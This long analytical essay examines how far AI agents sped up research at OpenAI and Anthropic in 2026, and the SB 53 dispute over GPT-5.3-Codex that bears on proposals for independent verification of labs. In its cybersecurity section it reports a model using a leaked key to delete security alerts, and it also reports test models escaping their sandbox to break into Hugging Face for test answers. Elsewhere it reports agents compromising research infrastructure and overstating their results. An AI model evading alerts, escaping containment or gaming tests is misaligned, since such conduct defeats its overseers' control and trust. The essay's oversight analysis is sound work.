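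The events of July suggest that agent use is only loosely tied to progress on new models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and computing power for that kind of training fell sharply. Yet the median researcher's spending on agents began rising sharply at about the same time and had roughly quadrupled by late August. Some of the additional agent work may have gone into moving experiments to the more secure systems, which was necessary but didn't improve OpenAI's models.

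How much faster research became is therefore a separate matter from how long the agents ran.

### How often did the agents succeed?

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often agents finished researchers' tasks with no human intervention. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

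The March figure is the closest in time to GPT-5.3-Codex's release. If February was similar, agents working alone failed at about three-quarters of the tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours. This is consistent with agents helping a lot with small jobs, or with larger ones when a researcher stepped in.

OpenAI also gave success rates for particular kinds of work between 1 August and 18 October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. Monitoring the training run was the first job that OpenAI credited to Codex in the passage Ball quoted, so agents' later success at it helps OpenAI's credibility. But the 79% rate comes from much stronger models, so it shows little about how well Codex did the job the previous winter. In January most agent use in research was for writing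 code, and monitoring was one of the categories that grew notably afterwards.

A high success rate may also be easier to achieve in monitoring than in other work, because much of a training run is presumably uneventful and an agent succeeds whenever it correctly reports no problem. Even a few failures could be serious, though, if the agent misses a fault that wastes a week of computing power.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify researchers' sessions and decide what counted as a success, measuring difficulty by the time a person would need. The figures exclude tasks whose outcome couldn't be established. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the figures in the two reports aren't directly comparable.

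Excluding uncertain cases can make the reported success rate very different from the true one. Suppose the November figures also exclude these cases, and that the classifier couldn't label a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The true success rate for those tasks in October could then be anywhere from 37%, if all the unlabeled ones failed, to 57%, if they all succeeded. The classifier can also mislabel tasks, for example by counting one as a success because the agent falsely reported finishing it.

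Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, a difficulty that EconoTimes mentions and OpenAI acknowledges. If agents succeeded at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones throughout, and routine tasks went from 26% to 72% of what researchers delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the models. But OpenAI says its researchers delegated higher-level and longer work as the year went on, which would tend to lower the rate. The models' ability could therefore have grown by more or less than the figures suggest.

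Ball's forecast depends little on whether the cause was better models or people learning which jobs to hand over, because both expand automation.

Automation had expanded least in choosing what to research. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens that agents produced. That share somewhat understates planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. The interviews in the November report are more informative. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement, complained of "AI slop", and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining. Ball had conceded in February that models were bad at coming up with hypotheses. If the researchers are right, automation had begun to reach the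 part of the job that he thought was furthest from being automated.

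## How much faster did AI research become?

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. That estimate comes from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside the company. It covers only one lab. In February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, the speed-up was probably under 50%.

A research speed-up of 2 means a lab makes two years' progress in one year. The speed-up is usually much smaller than the increase in the amount of work agents do, because agents speed up only some of the research.

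### Why faster coding helps less than it seems

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and an agent makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 4 days and the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 64 days and goes about 1.56 times as fast. Even if the agent coded instantly, the project would go only about 1.67 times as fast.

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, then

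speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| How much faster AI makes its share | AI's share is 40% | AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10 times | 1.56 | 3.57 |
| 100 times | 1.66 | 4.81 |
| Instant | 1.67 | 5 |

An agent that doubles the speed of 80% of the work saves slightly more time than one that does 40% of it a hundred times faster.

Researchers spend some of the other 60 days waiting for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If the chips were already always in use, coding faster would only lengthen the wait for them. Researchers would gain only if the agents also helped them choose better experiments or run them with less computing power.

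Work also queues up waiting for human decisions. Anthropic found that as its agents produced more code, people couldn't review it fast enough. Its staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

Amdahl's law can underestimate the speedup because it is based on a fixed mix of work. When code takes little effort to write, a researcher who would have spent a week deciding which of three designs to build can build all three, though testing them still requires chips.

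### The speed-up in February

The commenter from the AI Futures Project on Ball's essay estimated that research had sped up by less than 50%, slightly below the factor of 1.56 in the example. The commenter called this the "centaur" era, in which AI can do some parts of the research but nowhere near all of it.

Amdahl's law shows why the group expects a dramatic speed-up only at around full automation. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which are presumably the hardest.

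The comment linked to the group's forecasting model but gave no measurements. Still, the commenter believes in an intelligence explosion and had no obvious reason to understate what AI was already doing.

Better evidence from that month is hard to find. METR (2026) was running an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but more and more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Losing those developers probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was helping developers more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

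### Did OpenAI release models more often?

In the Marginal Revolution post, Cowen forecast monthly updates by extrapolating from the pace of GPT-5.3-Codex. At that pace, OpenAI could easily make four major updates in a year, and he thought that by about the third, the model might help enough for the next update to follow within a month.

OpenAI's main releases went like this:

| Model | Release | Time since the previous main model |
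|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 18 December 2025 | About a month |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 49 days |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 | Between February and July 2026 | See next row |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Third release in about five months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About two months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | About two months |

That is five models in the 285 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, or one every 57 days on average. The pace didn't rise during the year. If the new versions of Sol and Luna in August count as another release, the average falls to one every 48 days, which is still much slower than Cowen's monthly updates.

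The average gap of 57 days between models falls within Ball's bearish range of one to two months. The gap before GPT-5.3-Codex did too, so Ball's test depends on whether each model was "noticeably better" than the one before. If only three of the five were, the average gap between noticeably better models was 95 days, which is the pace Ball gives for the period before automated research.

GPT-5.3-Codex's own results are mixed. It scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about six and a half hours, practically the same length as for GPT-5.2 in December.

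### More releases, smaller steps

METR calls this length of task a model's time horizon. According to Anthropic, the horizons of the leading models used to double about every seven months, and later doubled about every four. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. They got these figures from new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

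If the horizon doubles every *d* months and a new model comes out every *g* months, each model can handle tasks roughly 2^(*g*/*d*) times as long as the last one.

| Period | Gap between models | Doubling time | Growth in task length per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning models (Ball's gap) | 7.5 months | 7 months | 2.1 times |
| After reasoning models (Ball's gap) | 3.5 months | 4 months | 1.8 times |
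| OpenAI, February to November 2026 | 1.9 months | 3.6 months | 1.4 times |

The last gap between OpenAI's model releases was nearly 50% shorter than the one before, but the doubling time fell by only 10%. So OpenAI's faster releases seem to largely reflect smaller improvements per model. This comparison is rough, because the doubling times cover the leading models from all companies and Ball gives the gaps in round numbers.

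The estimated doubling time is fairly robust to uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3. The change from 4 months to 3.6 is about as large as the variation between versions, so it is weak evidence of acceleration in 2026.

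The earlier change was larger, and it supports Ball's description of reasoning models as a step change. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

Public models also lag behind the ones labs use internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks the company's unreleased models rule this out. Evidence from inside a lab therefore helps in measuring the speed-up.

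### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's most widely quoted figures are about code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said in April that AI was writing a similar share of his company's code.

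Neither figure directly measures speed. Engineers who used to write code now spend time directing agents and reviewing their work. An agent may use 200 lines where a person would use 100, and people ask agents for tools and charts that they wouldn't have bothered to make by hand. Anthropic says that eight times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In July METR (2026) published an attempt to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. It uses a standard economic formula in which output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and only the amount of code has changed, output rises by the square root of the increase in code:

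8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

This is higher than the figure of about 1.78 that Amdahl's law would give if coding were eight times as fast, because the formula used here lets additional code make up for some of the other work. The formula also assumes that the new lines are as useful and concise as the old ones. If half of them are padding, the researcher's output only doubles, and if three-quarters are, it rises by about 40%.

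A lab's progress depends on chips as well as on its researchers' output. If labour and computing power contribute equally and only labour improves, taking the square root again gives the lab's speedup. Researchers who get 2.83 times as much done would then speed up the lab's research by a factor of about 1.7.

In a March survey of Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate from 130 people was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

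### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is much better evidence than a count of lines. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

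METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

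METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the difference, and the rate without it would have been 1.2. AI therefore made progress about 1.67 times as fast (2 / 1.2). The same calculation gives a speed-up of about 1.2 times for METR's low figure and 2.1 times for its high one. The speed-up over working with no AI at all would be higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

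METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so the new data centres that Ball expected in 2026 probably don't explain it.

Readers have to rely on METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's models are also running out of room to improve on the index's benchmarks, and the index covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that restriction and describes the company as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

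Anthropic had reported a similar figure in August, when it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the document containing that statement. Both estimates come from Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

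The result surprised some well-informed people, which makes it less likely that METR simply found what everyone expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Where the agents held research up

The need for human judgement still limited how much AI could speed up research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

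Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested that sort of judgement directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a project called CRUX. They took the main research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer.

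The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what makes research publishable. They tested good hypotheses on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings.
- They responded to criticism unimaginatively. AI reviewers never once accepted the papers over dozens of rounds, but the agents mostly added caveats.
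- They didn't back out of dead ends. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.
- They had little sense of their resources, and finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.
- They drifted away from their instructions, including strict limits on the length of the paper.

A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex reproduced nearly all of these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol came out about five months after GPT-5.3-Codex, so the earlier model would be unlikely to do better.

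Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A larger study, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), found similar problems in 800 attempts by eight models at 100 research tasks. In 78% of the attempts, the agents claimed more than their results supported. That figure may be higher because some of the models, such as GPT-5 mini, were small.

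OpenAI released stronger models after the CRUX tests, but METR's November report suggests that the weakness remained. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its researchers' job. Its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation, and that models had improved on the hard-to-score tasks too.

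These results are compatible with AI saving researchers a lot of time on narrower tasks. Kirgis and colleagues mention that in July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers multiple weeks. This is more specific than anything OpenAI had said about GPT-5.3-Codex. But the claim isn't in the 81-page system card, so outsiders again had to rely on the announcement alone.

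### Can the acceleration feed itself?

A twofold speed-up could be a one-off gain or the start of continued acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the lab stopped adding staff and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

In their model it depends on three quantities, each measuring how strongly one thing responds to another:

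1. How much additional research effort improves algorithms. Improvements tend to get harder to find, which lowers this number.
2. How much a more capable AI adds to research effort.
3. How much better algorithms raise the AI's capability.

The three factors multiply. If their product is above 1, each gain leads to a bigger one. If it is below 1, the gains shrink each round until they become negligible.

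Using a general index of AI capability, the economists estimate that the product passes 1 if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, or 60% of the threshold. Taken literally, this means a first gain of 10 units would lead to a second of 6, a third of 3.6 and so on, for a total of 25. A feedback loop that can't sustain itself could therefore still multiply the original gain by 2.5.

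The 9% figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and ample evidence shows that this help has been increasing. In a note on the paper, its two METR authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then becomes about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and further improvements to that process can't raise the gain past 2 times. Some processes also have a limit of their own. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. A lab might speed up for a year and then slow down again unless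 AI learned to help with the other processes.

### Which of Ball's cases fits best?

The evidence up to December 2026 favours Ball's bearish case, with a speedup near the low end of its range. In that case, the gap between models shrinks from three or four months to one or two, which is a speedup of 1.5 to 4 times. METR's central estimate of 2 falls within this range, as does the figure of 1.67 obtained by attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. But METR's low estimate of 1.3 would fall short even of the bearish case, and the public time horizons hardly show a second step change.

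Little so far fits the bullish case, in which AI suddenly solves problems that need new paradigms. Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it. He may be right about the direction, since agents are improving at every kind of work METR measures. But the CRUX agents failed at the decisions a closed loop would require, and Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether they are disappearing.

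## Why does the model reappear in Ball's case for independent verification?

GPT-5.3-Codex comes up again later in Part II because of a legal dispute. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing it, OpenAI denied this, and there was nobody both sides trusted to decide who was right. Ball uses the dispute to argue that outside experts should check what AI labs say about themselves.

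### The cybersecurity rating

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. It defines such a model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. The model might do so by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. But it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and complete attacks on simulated networks. It improved most on the simulated networks, where it succeeded at least once in 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario it set off too many alarms and got locked out. It then found a key that OpenAI had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the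 alerts and finished the job. (OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model failed the scenario after that.)

The model did worse on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from Irregular, a security company, solving none of them. OpenAI says that passing its three tests isn't enough to prove High capability, so the rating was a precaution.

A High rating calls for safeguards, and two kinds matter here. Misuse safeguards stop customers from using the model for attacks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and required heavy users of risky features to verify their identity. Misalignment safeguards protect against a model that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, including when they use it in-house. The dispute was about misalignment safeguards, which are especially relevant to automated research because a model that helps train its successor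 is in a good position to do damage.

### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI had already published its framework voluntarily for over two years. Violating it would previously have meant only breaking a promise, but could now bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

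Within a day of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI's framework required misalignment safeguards for a model with High cybersecurity capability, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called this "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules.

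OpenAI had already answered in a note in the system card, saying it had recently realised that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that the company's internal experts agreed.

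In the note, OpenAI admits that readers could take the framework to mean what the Midas Project said it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI presumably knows what it intended, but it can't expect everyone to take its word for this when it discovered the ambiguity just as the rule was about to bind it.

The claim about autonomy is also hard to assess. OpenAI says in the system card that it has no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, on which GPT-5.3-Codex had just gained 13 points. The card also describes the model's performance on the simulated networks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that the model could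 sabotage a lab for weeks without anyone noticing, which is closer to what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

OpenAI was also more cautious about cybersecurity than about long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out, but it treated the lack of evidence for long-range autonomy as enough reason to do without the safeguards. OpenAI monitored nearly all of its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm as an adequate safeguard would.

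### Did California act?

California doesn't appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

The state did sue OpenAI in November, over a different incident. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, apparently to look for the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report this. The law requires developers to report only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation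 OpenAI was running.

The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accordingly cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. But one of the allegations resembles the Midas Project's. The state says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

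The July incident made the February dispute look less like a technicality. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for models it uses internally. But the incident isn't evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous, because the July models were much stronger and OpenAI had switched off their safety filters for the test.

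In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of further violations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI had published a new framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The facts are much easier to check than in February, because anyone can read the system cards. Even so, OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and the disagreement remained unresolved.

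### What Ball proposes

Ball takes no side on the February allegation because he was advising an organisation that was drafting a report on how SB 53 was working. His tone isn't perfectly neutral, since he calls the Midas Project's posts "breathless". He says the merits of the allegation don't matter for his purpose. OpenAI now had a legal duty to follow a policy that was bound to contain ambiguities, and there was no trusted institution to resolve them, so people argued about it online.

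Ball models such an institution on the financial audit. If Walmart had to publish its income but nobody audited the figures, the public would have little reason to believe them. Private auditors solve this problem for fees that Ball puts at under 0.1% of a public company's revenue on average. He got this figure by having Codex analyse official data, then checked it roughly with Google.

He suggests something similar for AI:

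- Private organisations with technical expertise would check whether labs live up to their public claims about safety and security, and report what they found.
- Federal agencies would oversee these organisations, because the issues are national.
- The organisations could also advise the government on what automated AI research means for jobs, competition and national security.
- They would use AI for much of the work, which should keep the price low.

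Verification would not strictly require a new law. An insurer could make passing it a condition of covering some of a lab's legal liability.

Ball opposes government safety standards for now because he doubts officials could write good ones. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act mostly leave the details to the labs, which he considers partly a strength. He is more worried that neither law has a way to verify compliance. Early drafts of both required audits but did not specify who would do them or how the auditors would stay independent, and he thinks legislators were probably right to remove the requirement. He expected the time for verification to come within a year or two.

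### How far does the comparison with auditing go?

Financial auditors apply rules that the audited company didn't write, but under SB 53 each lab writes its own. This seriously weakens the comparison, because the February dispute was largely about what OpenAI's rule meant. A verifier could have checked which safeguards were in place and examined the evidence on autonomy. But if OpenAI is free to reinterpret its framework on the day of a release, the verifier can only confirm that the company complies with the new interpretation.

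The obvious remedy is for the verifier to review the framework and make the lab settle any unclear wording before it has to be applied to a model. Ball doesn't propose this specifically, but he expects verifiers to help develop common technical standards, which would eventually reduce the problem.

Ball names several ways the scheme could fail. One is that verification costs so much that new companies can't enter the market. Rough arithmetic suggests that the cost of a single study is manageable. SB 53's framework requirement applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and 0.1% of that is $500,000. METR's study of research at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, which a company at the threshold could probably afford. It might not be able to afford continuous monitoring of every model.

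Ball also worries about capture, in which verifiers become too lenient towards the labs or join them in lobbying for rules that keep out competitors. Financial auditing has the same weakness, since companies pay their own auditors. The insurance route might help a little because an insurer loses money if the verifier misses something, but insurers also want to sell policies. Finally, Ball worries that verification will turn into box-ticking. SB 53 could encourage this, because a lab can pass more easily by promising less in its framework.

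Ball disclosed a personal interest in the proposal. He was affiliated with Fathom, which promotes this type of private governance, and was an unpaid adviser to the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He also advised the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, and held a small equity stake in it. The stake could rise in value if labs needed insurance that depended on verification. But he had long been interested in the idea, building on the work of the scholar Gillian Hadfield, so the money is unlikely to explain his view.

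### Does Ball trust OpenAI or not?

Ball's two uses of GPT-5.3-Codex are in tension. He says OpenAI has demonstrated automated research, and his only evidence is the company's announcement. But he wants a trusted outsider to check the company's claim that it followed its safety framework. OpenAI kept most of the evidence for both claims private.

Ball can reasonably reply that if the public knows about automated research only from the labs, that is itself a reason for verification. If OpenAI's account is accurate, a company is handing important work to AI with almost no outside scrutiny. If the account is exaggerated, policymakers may be making plans based on an advertisement. An independent check would be useful either way, so the proposal doesn't depend on the announcement being true. Ball also says that trusting the labs is the best option for now, but that the trust shouldn't be blind,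 so he can consistently rely on their testimony while asking for better evidence.

The reply is less convincing about when verification should start. Ball wants to start soon because he thinks automation has begun and will grow quickly, but in February the claim that it had begun relied on the labs' own statements. If Codex had done little more than read logs, policymakers could have taken several years to design verification properly.

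Ball also leaves open whether the verifying organisations should study only research automation or other subjects too. He wants them to check claims about safety and security "first and foremost", and a claim that a model helped to create itself is not obviously about either. If they checked only safety and security claims, narrowly defined, nobody would check the announcement that he quotes at the start of his essay.

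The two questions about GPT-5.3-Codex overlap, however. OpenAI's announcement gives the impression that the model did much of its own development, while the company's defence under SB 53 depends on the model being unable to work independently for long. Both can be true if Codex did many short jobs with people directing it, which is also the most natural reading of OpenAI's examples. But the records of how Codex worked on the training run would also be evidence about its autonomy, so a verifier who checked the announcement's claims would have learned something about the legal defence.

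### What could a verifier check?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated and whether people can still oversee it. The table matches several of these metrics with OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.3-Codex. The middle column gives examples of records a verifier might ask for.

| What OpenAI said | Records that would test it | Closest metrics |
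|---|---|---|
| Codex helped to debug the training run | A list of faults, with who or what found each one, which model was running and how long the repair took | AI use in high-stakes decisions |
| Codex proposed fixes | Which fixes researchers adopted, and which of those later failed | Retrospectives on how well oversight worked |
| Many staff had fundamentally different jobs from two months before | Time records from before and after, and an anonymous survey | Researchers' time allocation; staff surveys |
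| Codex greatly accelerated the teams | Timed results for similar tasks, randomly assigned to people with and without Codex | Randomised comparisons of people and AI |
| The model lacked long-range autonomy | What Codex could do without asking, and any occasions when it got around its limits | AI permission lists; AI subversion incidents |

The list of faults would be the most valuable of these for judging OpenAI's claim. It could show whether an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex or an older model did the work, which is unclear from the announcement. If OpenAI kept ordinary logs, a verifier could probably answer this within a few days. Measuring the acceleration would be much harder, because the randomised comparison has to be run during the work and so can't be done for a model that is already finished.

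Another metric is the capital share of research spending, the part spent on things like chips instead of staff. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion on researchers and $6 billion on chips for research, which gives a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its spending on chips and hires nobody, the share rises to about 86%. This could mean that agents are doing work that new employees would have done, or just that the lab is running bigger experiments. A verifier would also need to know how the lab divides its computing power between agents and other uses, which is a separate metric on the list. A single release would hardly affect either figure, so they are better for tracking automation over several years than for testing the February announcement.

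Chan and colleagues make the same point more generally. They think no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but several can compensate for each other's weaknesses. For example, it would be worrying if a lab used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in the AI's work. They are particularly interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check work, or widen it by producing work faster than they can review it.

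Labs will not want to publish all of this, since spending and computing figures would help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with auditors or government officials, and recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of them. That fits Ball's idea of verifiers who report both publicly and privately. But the public then has to trust the verifier, as it already does with METR's study of Anthropic, from which Anthropic redacted the most informative evidence.

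### Verification since February

That study comes closest so far to what Ball described, and he had named METR in Part II as part of the existing ecosystem. But Anthropic took part voluntarily. California's experience with OpenAI suggests that a less willing lab could make verification very difficult. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, a private verifier without legal powers would fail unless the lab needed its approval, for insurance or some other reason.

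OpenAI has itself asked for stricter rules. In August, a month after the Hugging Face incident, it said SB 53 should require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, though it had lobbied against the law the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who warned that the extra costs could protect established labs from smaller rivals. This is the first of Ball's failure modes, and OpenAI had made much the same argument when it opposed regulation. In September the company also called for mandatory tracking of AI progress.

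In the autumn, AI companies began working to adopt a new safety framework laid out by President Trump. Duball describes the framework as self-regulatory in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Ball also prefers private bodies to government inspectors, but wants those bodies to be independent of the labs. If the labs police themselves under the new framework, the public will still have to take their word that they are complying.
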